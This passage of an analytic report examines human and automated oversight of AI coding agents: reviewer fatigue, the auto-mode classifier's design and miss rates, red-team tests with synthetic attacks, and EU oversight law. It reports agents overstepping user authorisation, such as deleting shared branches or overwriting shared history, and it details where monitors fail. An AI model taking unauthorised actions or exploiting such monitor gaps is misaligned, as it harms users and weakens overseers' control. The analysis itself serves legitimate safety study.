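| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, showing her everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, and showing her only the riskiest 64% lets through 42%. According to the formula, she misses none of the dangerous actions in the first 25 requests, an average of 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 60. That would be 52% overall if the dangerous actions were evenly spread. The 57% is higher, presumably because more of them came late in the list.

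The simulation involved no real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that this assumption leads directly to the main result, that more oversight can make a system less safe.

Without reviewer fatigue, the same risk scores lead to the opposite policy. Turan treats running an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. Asking is then worthwhile whenever there is more than a 2% chance that the action should be blocked, and the best policy by this measure was to ask about almost everything. A designer who ignores fatigue will therefore tend to ask reviewers about more actions than they can review attentively.

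### What an unnecessary request costs

The formula also shows how many more dangerous actions a reviewer will miss if one request is added to the queue. Suppose at least 65 requests are waiting for a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and a harmless one joins the front. Every other request moves back one place, so together they lose the first place, where she is fully reliable, and gain one at the back, where she is 20% reliable. If a share p of the waiting actions are dangerous, she will miss 0.8 × p more of them on average.

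So an action should go to the front of that queue only if its chance of being dangerous is above 0.8 × p. If 1% of the waiting actions are dangerous, the threshold is 0.8%, so it is better to automatically allow an action with a 0.5% chance. But on a day with fewer than 25 requests, asking about one more has no downside in the model.

Sending fewer requests helps only if the software picks the right ones. The same reviewer would catch about 56% of the dangerous actions if she saw all 100 requests in random order. If she saw only the 25 that the software ranked riskiest, she would catch every dangerous action among them but miss any among the other 75. She would catch more dangerous actions this way only if those 25 requests included more than 56% of them.

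Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so the best share to send to a person, 64%, isn't a sensible target for ordinary work. In OpenAI's sample, the automatic reviewer denied only about 1% of the actions that would have needed approval. When dangerous actions are that rare, the best share is presumably much smaller.

People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. Real reviewers may differ more or less, but a single cutoff is unlikely to suit all of them.

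A more serious problem is that the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Sending such reviewers fewer requests can keep them from getting worse but can't make them good at the job. They would also need more informative prompts, or some protection that doesn't depend on them.

### Ways to ask less often

Suppose an agent is updating an online shop. It edits the code, runs the tests, deletes old backups, puts the new version online and emails the customers.

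A sandbox is an isolated environment from which the agent can't reach the real shop, its backups or its customers. The agent can edit and test there without asking anyone. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The agent also has to leave the sandbox eventually to update the real shop. Turan points out another advantage of sandboxes. An agent without access to the real backups can't delete them, whether or not it asks for permission. A permission system stops only the actions that pass through it, and some agents ask only because someone configured them to.

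Fixed prohibitions block certain actions whatever the circumstances. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. A prohibition takes none of the reviewer's attention and works equally well at any hour. However, it also blocks the occasional legitimate deletion and can miss a command written in an unexpected form.

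Designers can also sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them:

| Step | Reversible? | Plausible harm | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | Yes, from saved versions | A bug | Allow, and review the finished change |
| Run the tests | Yes, in a sandbox | Very little | Allow in the sandbox |
| Delete old backups | No | Loss of the only copy | Ask |
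| Put the new version online | Usually, but not at once | Failed orders | Ask, and show the test results |
| Email the customers | No | Thousands of people misled | Ask, and show the message |

Tiered drug alerts work on much the same principle. With agents, however, the same command can belong in different rows depending on the circumstances. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last saved version, which is harmless if the developer has saved her work but destroys any work she hasn't saved. Anthropic therefore had its classifier check for unsaved work before allowing such commands. The classifier also checks whether the agent is about to send code to a private or public repository.

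A reviewer who approves an agent's whole plan makes one decision instead of dozens. But people often trust flawed plans, and agents often depart from a plan even when it is sound. A plan would probably give better protection if it spelled out the irreversible steps, such as "delete the backups made before March". Software could then stop the agent from deleting newer ones.

### How auto mode decides

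According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode automatically allows actions that only read or search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and reverse them later. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode keeps a user's narrow permission rules but suspends very broad ones, such as permission for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the check.

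The classifier assesses what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), the agent may try to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step then reconsiders what the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests of the original version, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second step cut this to 0.4%. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. These figures imply that d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second step did improve discrimination. It also demanded more evidence before blocking anything, which is why the misses increased.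 (The set of real overreaching actions contained only 52 cases, so both miss rates are rough.)

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but had said nothing about overwriting the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over any classifier in judging whether they agreed to an action, because they know what they meant.

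When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

A classifier could also choose which actions a person sees. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in those tests. It would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would make 48 decisions instead of 10,000, and about one in six of those actions would be dangerous. The higher rate should help her, since people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common. But she would never see the two dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

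### Does auto mode prevent more harm?

Anthropic argues that automatic review is safer than the typical user's current habit of clicking through prompts or switching them off. Its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the people in the tester study, and did as well late in a session as early on. This is a strong argument for automatic review when users have stopped reading requests, but not when they still read every one.

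Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could be higher or lower. Ordinary overreach does less damage on average, but it can be harder to distinguish from what the user wanted. The original version missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, but a much larger share of real overreaching actions.

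In real use, serious unintended harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where deleting records from a live database scores 7. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels that Anthropic checked.

The comparison isn't randomised, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The flagging could also make harm rates look different when they are the same. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 150 harmless ones under manual approval and 400 under auto mode, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found. The published figures don't rule this out, though nothing suggests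 that it happened.

The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If auto mode sessions therefore contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and the comparison understates auto mode's advantage. A randomised trial could settle this by assigning willing users to a mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

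Data from Anthropic's customers is weaker evidence. At the business software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing a false alarm. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show whether all of the blocks were justified or hardly any were.

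Some customers still keep people involved where mistakes would be serious. One Gusto engineer checks every action by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure, the systems that users depend on. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

### Redesigning the work instead

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also start from reviewer fatigue, but they want to change the reviewer's job as well as her workload. They argue that "Oversight degrades the overseer": long use of AI weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. If they are right, a developer who lets a classifier handle nearly everything will be badly prepared for the few decisions that still reach her.

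They also fear a feedback loop, because companies may treat users' approvals as evidence of good work and train their agents on them. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than an awkward one that lists doubts, so the training could favour agents whose plans discourage close reading. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but it would follow from ordinary training methods without anyone intending it.

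One of their remedies is deliberate friction. Before a consequential action, the reviewer could have to record her own view or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" If the shop's agent wanted to delete old backups, she might have to look up where the newest copy is and enter the location. Answering a ten-second question on each of 100 requests would take 17 minutes a day, and she would soon start clicking through the questions. Answering one on only the three most important requests would take half a minute. Friction therefore works best after something else has removed the routine requests.

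Another remedy is to rotate people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. This gives them a rest from reviewing and keeps them in practice. For long or high-stakes jobs, several people could share the oversight in shifts.

They also propose separating roles, so that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. A developer with a deadline tonight has more reason than a colleague to approve the new version of the shop. But the colleague knows less about what the developer asked for, which is what the classifier tends to get wrong. A separate reviewer is probably most useful when the danger doesn't depend on the user's intentions, such as when the agent is about to put untested code online.

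The two positions overlap, since Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want limits on what agents may do alone and automatic checks for properties that don't require human judgment. They differ mainly on what happens to people who rarely review anything. A year of auto mode could well leave a developer worse at recognising a dangerous command. But a developer who approves 97% of prompts, many of them by reflex, may not get much practice either. No study has compared the two kinds of developer over time.

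### Which of these proposals have been tested?

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Evidence from other settings supports some of its proposals, but none of the experiments described so far tested deliberate friction, rotation or separate roles on people approving an agent's actions.

The evidence is strongest for friction. In the meal experiment, it made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, though their overall accuracy hardly changed. Breaks also have some support, since a half-hour break restored performance on Mackworth's clock test. Airports use planted test errors, but there is better evidence that these measure skill than that they improve it.

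Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi support rotation with a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems while tasks moved between person and machine. That is some reason to try rotation with agents, but reviewing code is a very different job. They base their case for separate roles on the argument in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, not on an experiment. They also propose two warning signs, which they label as their own ideas. One is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other is an agent whose writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

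The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggest that people would welcome changes to the reviewer's job. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades, and they wanted clear responsibilities and contact with other reviewers. The researchers based design recommendations on these preferences but didn't test whether the resulting screens help anyone catch more errors.

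### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

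These rules don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the high-risk obligations took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the AI Act began to apply. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already regulated by other EU safety laws (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). An ordinary coding assistant isn't obviously a high-risk system, so Article 14 may never apply to most of the permission prompts developers see.

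Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. They worry that companies will simply add a warning. They think this wouldn't be enough, because the same article of the Act requires oversight to be effective. No court has settled the question.

The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. It can redesign the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer handles, which affects how tired she gets. Article 26 requires employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read as covering it.

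Proving a violation would be hard because a reviewer who approves one wrong decision may have trusted the machine too much or considered the case carefully and still made a mistake. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions and some agreement about which were right. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time records for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention.

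*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of checks, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. The choice matters because a checklist can miss failures that an experiment would catch. The permission prompt in Anthropic's tester study would probably do well on a checklist, since it displayed the command and let people refuse it, yet most of the testers approved the dangerous command. An experiment with planted test errors would expose the problem. Official technical standards could specify which kind of check is enough, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

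### When oversight rules protect the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to such rules more fundamentally. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them.

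Suppose a welfare agency buys software that often mistakes honest claimants for fraudsters. When critics ask the agency to drop it, the agency replies that a caseworker confirms every decision. That sounds reassuring even if she has two minutes per case and almost always agrees with the software. Her review doesn't make the software any better, but it lets the agency answer its critics and blame her for mistakes. If former employees described Cigna's process accurately, something similar happened there, since the doctors' signatures appeared to satisfy state rules requiring medical review.

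People can oversee algorithms in some kinds of review. Airport screeners caught most of the prohibited items in covert tests, and radiologists catch most cancers even in long sittings. Both are trained specialists who can see the evidence for themselves, and their employers measure their results. A caseworker with a risk score and a full queue is in a much weaker position to catch errors.

Green's objection is most convincing when nobody has measured whether the reviewers catch errors. Removing the oversight rule wouldn't help the honest claimant, because then no person would review the software's accusation against her. She would be better off if the agency had to show, before using the software, that caseworkers with a normal workload catch most of its false accusations, and had to drop the software if they don't.
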